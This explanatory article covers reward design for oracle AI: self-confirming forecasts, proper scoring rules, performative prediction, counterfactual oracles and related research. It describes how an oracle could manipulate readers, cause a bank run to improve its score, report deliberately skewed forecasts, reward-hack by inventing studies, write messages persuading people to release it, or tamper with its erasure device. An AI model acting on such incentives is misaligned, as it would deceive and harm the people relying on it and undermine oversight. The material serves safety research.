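# Reward design for oracle AI: systems that only answer questions or propose plans

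## What an oracle is and what it can be rewarded for

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI system that affects the world only through the answers or plans it gives to people. It responds with text or a number, and does not itself send emails, move money or run machines. This appeals to people who want help from a very capable system but prefer to take any actions themselves.

Developers still have to train such a system, which requires a measure of how good an answer is. The system tends to learn to give whatever answers score well. A measure meant to reward correct answers may in practice reward answers that are believed, that promise a great deal, or that steer the people who read them.

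Suppose a public health agency asks an oracle each autumn to predict how many people hospitals will admit with flu in the coming winter, and to propose a plan to reduce that number. These two requests raise most of the difficulties in rewarding an oracle, even though they look harmless because the agency's staff decide what to do with the replies.

### Oracles, advisers and agents

An agent takes actions itself and chooses them for their results. Byrnes (2019), in *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*, writes that an oracle only answers questions, while an agent might also send emails or control physical equipment. An agent working for the health agency would order the vaccine and text the patients, whereas an oracle would give the agency a page of suggestions.

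Oracles differ in what people ask of them. *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on the forum LessWrong, summarises a taxonomy that Luke Muehlhauser published from an older draft by Daniel Dewey. A predictor takes data and gives probabilities for future data. A question-answerer also takes a question. An adviser works out what people ought to do and outputs a plan. A predictor or a question-answerer would produce the flu forecast, and an adviser would produce the plan.

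An adviser still counts as an oracle, because people choose whether to carry out its plan. But its output is harder to score. A forecast can be scored by how far it was off, but judging a plan requires knowing what the agency cares about, including things nobody thought to mention, such as the harm to schools of closing for a month. In the taxonomy, building a safe adviser is as hard as giving a machine a full account of human values. Answering and advising also overlap in practice. If the agency asks how many admissions would follow from vaccinating schoolchildren first, the reply is a forecast but also partly advice about whom to vaccinate first.

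### Where the idea comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name, according to LessWrong. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) then examined ways to control such a system, including physical confinement ("boxing"). It also discussed how to measure an oracle's accuracy and how an oracle might exploit its users' psychological weaknesses to manipulate them. It concluded that an oracle is probably safer than an equally capable AI that is free to act.

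In the same year Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that safety researchers were neglecting a simpler possibility, which he called a tool. His example was Google Maps, which scores many routes, displays the best one, and lets a user who dislikes it change a setting to see another. He described tools and agents as programs that both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. An agent then executes that action, while a tool displays it along with its likely intermediate results and other actions that scored well. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect a tool to trick its users, because it has no instruction to maximise anything through what it displays. He contrasted tools with the oracles he had read about, which had goals of their own and which people hoped either to confine or to make helpful.

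The argument depends on the two steps being separate, as Karnofsky specified. In a route planner they are, because programmers wrote the display independently of the search, but in a language model that learns from scores on its finished answers they may not be. The training that shapes the model's calculation also shapes its explanation, so the explanation can drift towards whatever wording earns a high score. Such a system may look like a tool but lack the separation that made the tool reassuring.

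Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose institute Karnofsky was criticising, replied within months in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He called the proposal a "planning Oracle" and asked what, mathematically, such a system would select its output for. Suppose it selects for predictions that the user understands and that come true. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that death is near and unavoidable, the patient commits suicide in despair, and the disease is gone at no cost. Selecting for good results instead of accurate beliefs creates a different problem, because a false statement might be what leads people to the good result. Selecting for the user's happiness would favour talking the user into taking drugs. Yudkowsky did not claim that any of these failures was certain, but he argued that "just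 make suggestions" does not specify what counts as a good suggestion, and that the danger lies in how this is defined.

According to Grace's summary, *Superintelligence 15* (2014), Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) allows for an oracle to be either a tool without goals or a goal-directed agent that can act only by answering. Bostrom compares the oracle with the genie, which carries out a command and waits for another, and the sovereign, which pursues long-range aims on its own. Each type could more or less imitate the others, so the choice between them is about control rather than ultimate ability. For example, if an agency carries out every plan its oracle proposes without reading it, the oracle works much like a genie.

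Karnofsky also expected tools to be the normal form of advanced AI, because most software could run that way. Yudkowsky replied that most software acts without human approval, as when a car adjusts its fuel mix or a trading program places orders. Yudkowsky turned out to be right on this point, since the leading models of late 2026 work as agents. But answering questions and drafting plans are still among their most common uses, and anyone who trains a model for those uses faces the oracle's reward problem, whatever else the model can do.

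### Reward, judge and episode

Nobody can write out the correct flu forecast in advance, so the system learns by trial and error. It produces an answer, something scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the system's internal settings to make high-scoring answers more likely. This score is called the reward. The agency might deduct one point for every thousand admissions by which a forecast is off. The judge is the person, model or program whose verdict sets the reward. A short program that reads hospital records could judge the forecast, while a panel of epidemiologists might judge the plan.

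A reward shapes a system's behaviour without determining what the system wants, or whether it wants anything. Two oracles could give identical forecasts throughout training, even if one had learned an accurate model of how flu spreads and the other an accurate model of which figure the agency would publish. Both would earn the same reward, and nobody could tell them apart from their scores until a year when the agency miscounted. Whether a trained predictor has goals at all is also disputed. It is therefore safer to treat a reward as evidence about which habits training will strengthen than as a description of a motive.

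An episode is the stretch of behaviour over which the reward is added up. For an oracle, it is usually one question and its answer, but it could be longer. If the agency asked for a forecast every week and trained the system on its total score for the winter, an October answer that persuaded the agency to count admissions in a more predictable way would raise the system's score in January. Myopic training removes that gain by rewarding each answer separately, so that later rewards don't reinforce earlier answers. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) called a restriction of this kind crucial for one of their designs. They warned that without it, an oracle might give a series of answers that are each safe alone but dangerous together.

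"Myopic" refers to which rewards count towards an answer, not how soon they arrive. A forecast made in September can be an entire episode even if it isn't scored until April. In those seven months people read the forecast and act on it, and myopic training does not prevent their actions from changing the number that decides the score.

### Incentives and reward hacking

A system has a control incentive over some part of the world if changing that part would raise its reward. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) define this precisely in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, where they call it an "intervention incentive". A system has this incentive over a variable if its maximum expected reward would be higher if it could choose how that variable behaves as well as choosing its own outputs.

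Their running example is a program that recommends how many calories a person should eat, using data from a step counter, and is rewarded for the person's fitness. The program has a control incentive over physical activity, because more activity would raise fitness directly. It also has one over the step counter's firmware, because better firmware would give it better information. It has no control incentive over another program's estimate of walking distance computed from the same step count, because that estimate adds no information and doesn't affect the reward.

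Everitt and colleagues also proved that incentives can be tested for using only a causal diagram, in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. The test is to remove the arrows that carry useless information to the decision, then look for a path of arrows from the variable to the reward. If there is no path, no incentive can exist. If there is one, an incentive exists for at least some values of the quantities involved, but not necessarily all. An incentive does harm only if the system can act on it. For example, a flu forecaster would score better if the virus never mutated, but it has no way to prevent mutations.

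An ordinary question-answering system has both the incentive and the means to influence events. Its reward depends on whether its answer proves correct, which depends on the state of the world, and readers act on the answer. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the system gains from influencing events, for example by forecasting a bankruptcy that the forecast itself triggers. Armstrong and O'Rourke had already argued that even a perfectly contained oracle can affect the world through its answers. As a precaution, they assumed the worst case of an arbitrarily intelligent system trying to escape, which few people would say describes current models. They also suggest a milder, existing example, in which news aggregators weakly manipulate readers by feeding them stories that reinforce their views.

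Reward hacking means getting a high reward by behaviour that the designers did not want. Single-step reward hacking takes only one answer, as when a flu plan cites five impressive studies that do not exist and the panel does not look them up. Multi-step reward hacking needs several outputs to work together, as when the October advice on counting makes the January forecasts easy. Everitt and colleagues cite a demonstration that the right sequence of moves makes *Super Mario* run arbitrary code. A system rewarded for its score could in principle use such a sequence to set the score without playing the game through. Myopic training removes the gain from schemes that earn their reward across episodes, but it does not prevent the system from inventing studies, because that is rewarded immediately.

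### What a reward can draw on

Some answers can be checked against a known fact or a proof. The agency knows last winter's admissions, and a computer can check each line of a formal proof. Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it, as in Yudkowsky's example of the Rubik's Cube. Mathematicians and programmers took about thirty years to prove that twenty moves always suffice, but anyone can test a proposed solution by turning the faces. Rewards based on such checks are hard to game and do not depend on how readers react, but they cover few of the questions an agency would want an oracle to answer.

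The flu plan has no answer key. The agency can ask a judge to rate the plan before anyone uses it. This is quick and lets the judge reject a harmful plan, but the rating depends on what the judge can see. Yudkowsky imagined an oracle that names a DNA sequence and states that the resulting protein will cure cancer, when no human can verify even that the protein will fold as described. Grace raised a related worry about systems that preview their actions. A preview of anything large must omit most of the details, so whoever reviews it depends on the system to include any that would change their verdict.

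The remaining option is to wait and reward the oracle for what happens. Armstrong and O'Rourke considered an oracle that picks the most promising research project from a list. Funding only its choice would leave nothing to compare the result with, so they proposed also funding a randomly chosen project and rewarding the oracle for how much better its pick turned out. Real results are harder to fake than good impressions, but they arrive late and are partly due to luck. Once the reward depends on them, the system also has an incentive to control them and whoever measures them.

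Each of these sources rewards outputs that some judge can recognise as good. The central question in designing a reward for an oracle is when the outputs that are easy to judge good are also good. For a Rubik's Cube solution the two coincide. For a flu plan they can come apart badly, and a more capable system may widen the gap, because it is better at finding whatever the judge will like. (Misuse is a separate matter. As Gwern (2016), in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, notes, people can turn even a safe and obedient oracle to bad ends, and a better reward for its answers would not stop them.)

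The gap could affect the health agency in three ways. First, a forecast of a severe winter may change the outcome. It may prompt a vaccination drive that keeps patients out of hospital and makes the forecast wrong, or it may be self-confirming, because hospitals open extra beds and admit milder cases until the forecast comes true. Second, a plan that is claimed to halve admissions may be rated above one with an honest estimate of a one-tenth cut, if the panel rates the claimed cut and not the chance of achieving it. The first plan is a wishful idea. Third, even if the forecasts are sound and the plans workable for ten years, the agency may let its own modellers go, and then nobody on the staff can plan for a winter without the oracle or tell when it has begun to go wrong.

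## Rewarding forecasts that change what they forecast

The obvious way to reward a forecaster is to score its forecast against what happened. Under some scoring rules, a forecaster maximizes its expected score by reporting what it believes, but only if the forecast doesn't affect the event. When people act on a forecast, an oracle may be able to raise its score by giving a forecast that changes the event.

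### Scores that make honesty pay

Suppose an oracle reports a probability p that a certain bank will fail this year. Let y be 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives. The quadratic score, or Brier score, assigns the oracle a loss of (p − y)², and the oracle's reward is the negative of this loss. A forecast of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.01 if the bank fails and 0.81 if it survives.

If the true probability of failure is q, the expected loss is

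q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only (p − q)² depends on the report, and it falls to zero when p = q, so an oracle that believes q does best by reporting q. A scoring rule is called proper if its expected value is highest when the forecaster reports its true belief, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. Another strictly proper score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Developers use it to train language models to predict text.

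The other term, q(1 − q), measures how uncertain the event is. It is 0.25 for a fair coin and zero when the outcome is certain. The proof can ignore this term because it assumes that the oracle's report doesn't affect q. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, note that most work on scoring rules makes this assumption, and that John McCarthy stated it explicitly in 1956. If the forecast can change q, the oracle can also reduce its loss by making the event less uncertain.

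### A forecast that ruins a bank

Now let the depositors read the forecast. If it is below 0.5 they leave their money where it is, and the bank fails with probability 0.02. Otherwise they rush to withdraw, and it fails with probability 0.99. A published forecast of 0.02 is then correct, and so is a published forecast of 0.99. Both are self-confirming. If f(p) is the probability of the event once people have read the forecast p, a self-confirming forecast is one for which f(p) = p, which mathematicians call a fixed point. (The sociologist Robert Merton, who coined "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948, also used a run on a bank as an illustration. "Self-confirming" is slightly broader, since it also covers a forecast that the sun will rise, which causes nothing.)

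Both forecasts state the probability exactly, so only the uncertainty term remains. The expected loss is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196 for the reassuring forecast and 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 for the alarming one. No other forecast does better than these two, so a reward for accuracy favours the alarming forecast, which ruins the bank.

The reward favours whichever outcome is closer to certain, not bank failure as such. If calm depositors cut the risk of failure to 0.005, the reassuring forecast would have the lower loss, at about 0.005. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a forum post later developed into a paper, proves the general result. Under any strictly proper score that treats the two outcomes alike, the self-confirming forecast further from 0.5 scores better. The post warns that a very capable oracle might therefore push towards highly predictable worlds, in which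 people are more likely to be dead or under a machine's control. It concedes that a single yes-or-no prediction may not change the world much, though the influence of many could add up.

Designers can change which outcome the score favours, for example by adding one point to the oracle's reward whenever the bank survives. The score remains strictly proper, because an oracle without influence over the outcome cannot affect the bonus. When the forecast does influence the outcome, the reassuring forecast now scores 0.96 on average and the alarming one almost nothing. But this rewards the oracle for keeping the bank open, and the designers would have to decide for every question which outcome they want. Propriety guarantees honesty only when the forecast does not affect the outcome, so it does not determine how the oracle should use its influence.

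The incentive in the bank example is also small. The two forecasts differ by less than 0.01 in expected loss, while the loss on any one bank varies between almost zero and almost one. Learning which forecast scores better by trial and error would be slow, because it would take about 1,200 banks per forecast to distinguish the difference clearly from chance. But an oracle that already had a good model of depositors, and chose forecasts by their expected score, could work this out without first causing any banks to fail.

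### Why the best-scoring forecast can be false

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that the best-scoring forecast usually isn't true once published, unlike in the cases discussed so far.

At a different bank, depositors react gradually. Each percentage point on the forecast moves the probability of failure by a quarter of a point, and the only self-confirming forecast is 0.3. Reporting 0.3 gives an expected loss of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Reporting 0.2 calms some depositors and lowers the true probability to 0.275. The forecast is then wrong by 0.075, which adds 0.0056 to the expected loss, but the uncertainty term falls to 0.1994. The total is 0.205, which is lower than the honest forecast's loss and is the lowest available.

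This happens because the penalty for inaccuracy grows with the square of the error, while the gain from a more predictable event grows in proportion to the shift. A small enough step from an honest forecast in the right direction therefore raises the expected score, unless the forecast is 0.5 or has no influence at that point. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if readers' reactions vary smoothly and come from a sufficiently spread-out distribution, the best-scoring report has zero probability of being a self-confirming forecast strictly between 0 and 1.

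In the paper's example, a newspaper's AI predicts the probability of a bank run. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are self-confirming, but none of them minimizes expected loss under the Brier score. The AI minimizes it by announcing that a run is certain, which makes the probability of a run 0.946.

The same authors give an upper limit on the error of the best-scoring report. For a yes-or-no event under the Brier score, the error is at most the strength of the forecast's influence times the report's distance from 0.5. In the example with gradual depositors, the limit is 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075, which equals the actual error. With an influence of 0.25, the worst case is a forecast of zero for an event that happens one time in eight.

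A different scoring rule can make the error as small as the designer likes, but only for yes-or-no questions, and only if the reward for accuracy varies enormously between probabilities. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents near one half. An AI system trained this way might forecast badly wherever the reward for accuracy was low. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error, and when the forecast's influence is small, the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to it. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 random worlds with five possible outcomes and found that the best-scoring report was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities. Those worlds were mathematically convenient, and real readers may react quite differently, so the figure shows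 only that the error need not be tiny.

Other researchers change the set-up as well as the score. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to the model and finds a simple class of scores that discourages manipulation. Boeken and colleagues ask for forecasts conditional on the variable through which the forecast affects the outcome, such as how much money depositors withdraw. A correct answer then exists whatever the oracle reports, but ordinary proper scores still fail to elicit it.

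### Refitting and optimising

All of this assumes an oracle that knows how readers will react and picks the report with the highest expected score. Whether training produces such an oracle depends on how the training uses the outcomes. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) provides the general theory and calls a prediction "performative" if it influences what it predicts. In the paper's example, a lender estimates that an applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

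Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two senses of "best model". A performatively stable model is the best fit to the data that appear once people use it, so refitting it to those data changes nothing. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss of any model when each is scored on the data that its own use produces. For a single forecast under a strictly proper score, "stable" means "self-confirming".

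The goal of repeated refitting is a stable forecast. With the gradual depositors, suppose the oracle first publishes 0.6. The bank then fails with probability 0.375, so the developers refit the oracle to report 0.375. The next rounds give 0.319 and 0.305, and the forecasts settle at the honest 0.3. An optimiser that took its own effect into account would settle at 0.2. At the first bank, where depositors panic at 0.5, the forecast stays on whichever side of 0.5 it starts. An initial forecast of 0.4 leads to 0.02, and one of 0.6 leads to 0.99. Refitting can therefore lead to the bank's failure, even though it does not select forecasts for the better score that failure would bring.

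Refitting may also never settle. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges if the loss function is sufficiently well behaved and the model's influence is weak enough, and that it can fail to converge without any one of these conditions. Suppose every flu forecast of a severe winter prompted enough vaccination to make the winter mild, and every forecast of a mild winter led enough people to skip the vaccine to make it severe. Refitting would then alternate between the two forecasts forever, and each would be wrong. A forecast of 0.5 every year would score best, but it would never be right either and would give the agency no useful information.

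The two approaches give similar models when influence is weak, and Perdomo and colleagues bound the distance between them. Which is better depends on the user. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) argues that stable models can be far from optimal for the decision maker, and develops methods for optimising a model while accounting for its effect on what it predicts. This makes sense for a lender if the loss function measures what the lender cares about. An oracle's accuracy score does not measure whether the bank's customers keep their savings, so the same methods would train the oracle to make outcomes more predictable even when customers lose their savings as a result.

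Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, connect this to how developers train neural networks. Ordinary gradient training treats the observed outcome as fixed and moves the forecast towards it. On average this moves p towards f(p), and the average change is zero once they are equal. A policy gradient, the usual method in reinforcement learning, instead tries different forecasts and makes those that scored well more likely. If each forecast has already influenced the outcome used to score it, its score includes the benefit of having made the event more predictable, so training moves towards the optimal forecast instead of the honest one. Even with ordinary gradient training, developers can unintentionally select for influence as well as accuracy if they run many versions of the procedure and keep whichever had the lowest total loss while people were using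 its forecasts.

Even an honest forecaster may have several self-confirming answers available, and something must determine which one it gives. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, regards this choice as the real danger, because people consult an oracle precisely in order to let its answers influence them. His proposal is to have the oracle report a set of probabilities, fixed in advance by a mathematical rule. The rule starts from what would happen if the oracle declined to answer, adds what would happen if people acted on any part of the set so far, and repeats until nothing new appears. If silence leaves the first bank's risk at 0.02, the procedure stops immediately and the oracle reports 0.02. Heitzig also describes a variant that includes every self-confirming answer, which at this bank would report both 0.02 and 0.99 and leave the depositors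 to guess. Neither version is a reward. Both need an oracle that already estimates people's reactions honestly, and proper scores have trouble eliciting sets. (A counterfactual oracle removes the influence instead, since only answers that nobody reads earn it a reward, as *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) illustrates.)

### "It only wants to be accurate"

People sometimes argue that a forecaster must be harmless because accuracy is all it wants. Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

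1. Training rewards the oracle only for accurate forecasts.
2. The oracle therefore aims only at accurate forecasts.
3. The only way to make a forecast more accurate is to learn more about the event and report it faithfully.
4. Learning about events and reporting them faithfully is harmless.
5. So the oracle is harmless.

When a forecast affects the event it predicts, an oracle can become more accurate by means other than learning and faithful reporting. The oracle at the first bank can improve its score by causing a run, and the one at the second can do so by reporting a number that is wrong by its own calculations. Neither needs any aim besides accuracy. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* compares such an oracle to a trader who has bet on an election. The trader's bets may begin as honest expressions of belief, but holding them gives the trader a reason to influence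 the result.

A system trained for accuracy may not aim at accuracy. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) explicitly does not assume that models generally maximise accuracy, although it argues that a model that did would look for stable and likely self-confirming forecasts, even if it cared only about the current question. This doubt gives us less reason for alarm, but it doesn't support the argument that an oracle is harmless, because that argument depends on accuracy being the oracle's only aim.

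The argument is much stronger for an oracle trained only on events that were over before it made its forecasts. Treutlein and Hudson point out that influencing outcomes brings no advantage on historical data, so training should not strengthen any tendency to do it. Any reassurance then comes mostly from the use of past events, and little from the goal of accuracy.

### Language models trained to forecast

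Since 2025 several groups have used reinforcement learning to train language models to forecast, often with the Brier score as the reward. This training can reinforce forecasts that score well because they changed the outcome, so it matters whether these groups' forecasts affected the events they predicted.

In the best documented case, the forecasts could not influence the outcomes because the events were already over. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a model with 14 billion parameters on 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, and later added 100,000 automatically generated ones. The model saw only news headlines from before each forecast date. On 1,265 later questions, its average Brier loss was 0.190, compared with 0.202 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.151 for the market's own prices. The model also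 made a profit in simulated bets against the market, which did not move prices.

One version of the model drifted towards extreme forecasts, with 39% of its answers in the top or bottom tenth of the scale and many at exactly 0 or 1. Turtel and colleagues attribute this to a training step that rescaled the rewards for each question and so weakened the penalty for rare, large mistakes. The model could not have been making events more predictable, because they had already happened. An oracle that favours predictable worlds might also make extreme forecasts, but such forecasts alone are poor evidence that it has learned to influence events.

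*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes training a smaller model in a similar way, on about 50,000 questions whose answers were again already known when the model made its forecasts. Combining the Brier score with a reward for correct answers worked better than using the Brier score alone, because the Brier score gave the model little incentive to guess on hard questions.

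*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the bank example. Every evening the system collects questions about the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall within a certain range. A language model searches the web and gives a probability, which the system stores. About a day later, the system looks up the outcome, computes the reward and updates the model. The events haven't happened yet when the model answers, so in principle an answer could affect them. But training doesn't require anyone to read or act on the forecasts. Someone acting on a forecast wouldn't change the weather in Dallas, but could greatly affect a share price or a bank.

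If a company sold such forecasts to traders while continuing to train on the results, whether the model learned to exploit its influence could depend on how the training method compared rewards. Turtel and colleagues tested a common method that samples several forecasts for each question and compares each one's reward with the group's average. Suppose the company published one of those forecasts and scored all of them against the same outcome. A more predictable outcome would raise every forecast's expected reward equally, and the comparison would cancel the gain. Without the rescaling step, the method would then push the model towards self-confirming forecasts, much as refitting does. A method that compared each reward with a fixed baseline would keep the gain, so the model could learn to pursue it.

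Episode length also matters. *AlphaBet* (2026) describes forecasting agents that maximise their total score over a series of forecast dates. It equates maximising this total with closing two gaps, one in what the agent knows and one in how faithfully it reports what it knows. This assumes the agent has no other way to raise its score, which is true only if the forecasts do not affect the outcomes. If people acted on the forecasts, an early forecast that made the event easier to predict would improve every later score in the series. Myopic training would remove this gain.

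Training a model to make forecasts can also change what it forecasts. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained four language models to predict their own behaviour, using records of what each had done before. The models learned to make the predictions, but the training also changed how they behaved, so a model could end up accurately describing an earlier version of itself. This happened without any reader reacting to the predictions, and a single round of refitting was not enough to catch up with the change it had caused.

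## Scoring only unread answers, or allowing only a few answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed two designs to keep an oracle from manipulating its readers to earn a higher reward. A counterfactual oracle earns a reward only on rare occasions when nobody reads its answer. A low-bandwidth oracle always has readers, but it must choose from a short list of answers that its designers believe are safe.

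### Rewarding an answer that nobody reads

Suppose the health agency wants a forecast of F, the number of flu admissions next winter. It would use a counterfactual oracle as follows.

1. The oracle produces a forecast, o, and a computer stores it where nobody can see it.
2. A random device decides whether to hide the forecast for good. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure event, E. Its probability, ε, is small, perhaps one in a hundred.
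3. If there is no erasure, the oracle receives a reward of zero and its episode ends. Only then does the agency read the forecast.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the forecast. An automated system waits until spring, looks up the admissions in a source that the designers chose beforehand, and rewards the oracle using a proper scoring rule, S.

The reward is therefore

R = I_E S(F, o),

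where I_E is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise. If S is minus the squared error, the expected reward is

−ε[(o − E(F | E))² + Var(F | E)].

Here E(F | E) is the expected number of admissions given that nobody reads the forecast, and Var(F | E) is the variance under the same condition. The variance corresponds to the uncertainty term q(1 − q) in the bank example, but a counterfactual oracle cannot shrink it, because it covers only winters in which nobody sees the forecast. Only the squared term depends on o, and it falls to zero when o = E(F | E). The best answer is therefore an honest forecast of what would happen if nobody read it.

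Suppose the bank whose depositors panic at a forecast of 0.5 has a 0.02 risk of failure when they hear nothing. In the erased episodes, a forecast of 0.02 then has an expected loss of about 0.02, and a forecast of 0.99 has one of about 0.96. The alarming forecast no longer reduces the oracle's loss, because depositors never see it in the episodes that are scored. The same reasoning applies to the worst case that Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed, in which some message would persuade its readers to release the oracle. Such a message brings the oracle no reward, because the episode ends with a reward of zero before anyone reads it.

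The value of ε doesn't affect which answer is best, but the random device must be independent of the answer. Under this scoring rule, the reward for an erased episode is almost always negative, so an oracle that could influence the device would get more reward by preventing erasures.

The design also works for answers more complicated than one number. The agency could ask which flu strain will be the most common and how likely that is. Suppose the oracle names a strain and gives it probability o. After an erasure, it receives a reward of 2o − o² if the strain turns out to be the most common and −o² if not. If the true probability is p, its expected reward is 2op − o². This is highest at o = p, where it equals p². The oracle therefore does best by naming the most likely strain and stating its probability honestly.

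### The design as a causal diagram

Everitt and colleagues diagram an ordinary question-answering system with two arrows. The first runs from the answer to the state of the world and represents the system's means of influencing events. The second runs from the state of the world to the reward and represents its incentive to do so. A counterfactual oracle never has both arrows at once. In "read mode" people read the answer, but the reward is always zero, so the second arrow is missing. In "reward mode" the reward depends on the world, but nobody reads the answer, so the first arrow is missing. The oracle would still score better in reward mode if the world were more predictable, but it has no means of making it so.

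*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* represents the design with two copies of the world. The answer affects the actual world, where people read it, while the reward depends on a copy where they don't. Since no path leads from the actual world to the reward, the oracle has no control incentive over the actual world. The diagram describes a system that engineers have built correctly. If an erased answer leaks, or the oracle can tamper with the scoring, the real system has causal links that the diagram omits.

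### An experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on an invented market of 26 companies. If nobody saw a forecast, the companies' profits were 25, 24, 23 and so on down to zero. If investors and customers saw one, the company's profit became 0.7 times its undisturbed profit plus 0.6 times the forecast. The oracle was a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. It received only a company's identity, predicted its profit, and learned only from erased episodes.

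If the company's undisturbed profit is 6, a counterfactual oracle should forecast 6. Publishing this forecast raises the profit to 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8, so the forecast is 1.8 too low. The self-confirming forecast x satisfies x = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6x, which gives x = 10.5.

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's plots, the network's squared error in erased episodes fell to zero during training. Its error on published forecasts levelled off well above zero because the network was still predicting profits in a market that had seen no forecast. A network that has learned every undisturbed profit perfectly will underestimate each company's profit after publication by 30% of the undisturbed figure. Across the 26 companies, this gives a mean squared error of about 19, or a typical miss of a little over 4.

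The curves confirm that training on this reward produces the result derived algebraically. They are not evidence that the design restrains a manipulative system, since this network had no information about investors and could not have planned to influence them. In this market, ordinary refitting on published results would have served readers better. It would have moved the forecast for the same company from 6 to 7.8, then to 8.88, and eventually to 10.5, which is correct once published and harms nobody. The counterfactual design is more useful in cases like the bank, where several forecasts are self-confirming and one of them leads to disaster.

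### The cost of erasures

Because the oracle learns only from erased episodes, it learns slowly. If it makes one forecast a week and ε is one in a hundred, it gets a scored answer about every two years. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, count this slow learning among the design's main drawbacks, along with the useful information that goes unused whenever people read the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke speed up learning by letting a single erasure cover many questions and adding the scores together.

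The rare scored answers have one advantage over a large archive of old questions, which is that they come from the questions people are asking now. The forum post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* describes the design as a version of ordinary supervised learning, in which a system learns to match correct answers that it had no part in producing, except that training never stops and the training examples are picked at random from current questions. The post uses an argument from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano that if the oracle cannot predict which answers will be scored, the scored questions cannot differ systematically from the others, so good performance on the scored questions should carry over to the rest. This argument does not apply to an archive, because next winter's questions may differ from those of the last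 ten winters.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes an oracle that needs no real erasures. The oracle plans with a learned model of the world. In the model, people see a blank screen whatever the oracle answers. The oracle finds the answer that would score best in that imaginary world, then displays it on a real screen. The agency can read every forecast, and nobody has to wait two years for a training example.

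The difficulty moves to the learned model, which must predict how people behave after seeing a blank screen, although its records contain no blank screens. Holtman suggests using records of times when people received an answer to a different question. If the agency has just received an answer about hip fractures, it knows no more about flu than if it had seen a blank screen. But this works only if the model can recognise which past answers were irrelevant. A forecast of hip fractures that led hospitals to add beds could still affect how many flu patients they admit.

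### When the unread world is the wrong one

Heitzig argues that a counterfactual answer rests on a false premise, because the condition "nobody reads this" fails as soon as someone reads the forecast. If the outcome depends on what readers believe, the forecast describes a world they are not in. He therefore prefers to ask what will happen once people have read the answer. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) takes the same approach and relies on explicit, audited criteria to choose among self-confirming answers.

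How much this matters depends on what the reader wants the forecast for. Suppose the oracle forecasts 20,000 flu admissions, the agency responds with a vaccination drive, and hospitals admit 12,000. The forecast was wrong about the actual winter, but the agency learned from it what would have happened without the drive, which it needed to know when deciding whether to run one. Holtman similarly notes that people who ask an oracle to identify risks hope its predictions will be self-defeating. But a hospital manager deciding how many nurses to hire after the drive needs a forecast that accounts for it. For that purpose 20,000 is the wrong number, and training on unread answers doesn't reward the oracle for giving the right one.

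Rubi and Johannes consider other imaginary worlds for the oracle to describe. In one, no oracle exists. People there would have a strong motive to build one, so the designers would have to make oracles impossible, and such a world might be too unlike ours to be informative. No one knows how to train for it either, because no real episode takes place in it. In another world, people see a forecast from a much simpler oracle with fixed outputs. In the market of 26 companies, suppose the simple oracle always says 10. The company with an undisturbed profit of 6 then earns 4.2 + 6 = 10.2, so the main oracle forecasts 10.2. Publishing that forecast leads to a profit of 10.32, which reduces the error from 1.8 to 0.12.

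The improvement depends on the choice of stand-in. In the bank example, a simple stand-in oracle that always reports 0.6 would cause a run in the imaginary world. The main oracle would then correctly report 0.99 for that world, and publishing this would cause a run in the real world. Rubi and Johannes note that the choice of stand-in would be dangerous if the main oracle could influence it. The bank example shows that a careless choice by an honest designer could also do harm.

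### Asking again

After an erasure, the agency still needs a forecast, but Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking another oracle for one. If the first oracle expects the agency to do this, its best answer is a forecast of a winter in which people read the second oracle's answer, whereas the agency wanted a forecast of a winter in which people read neither answer.

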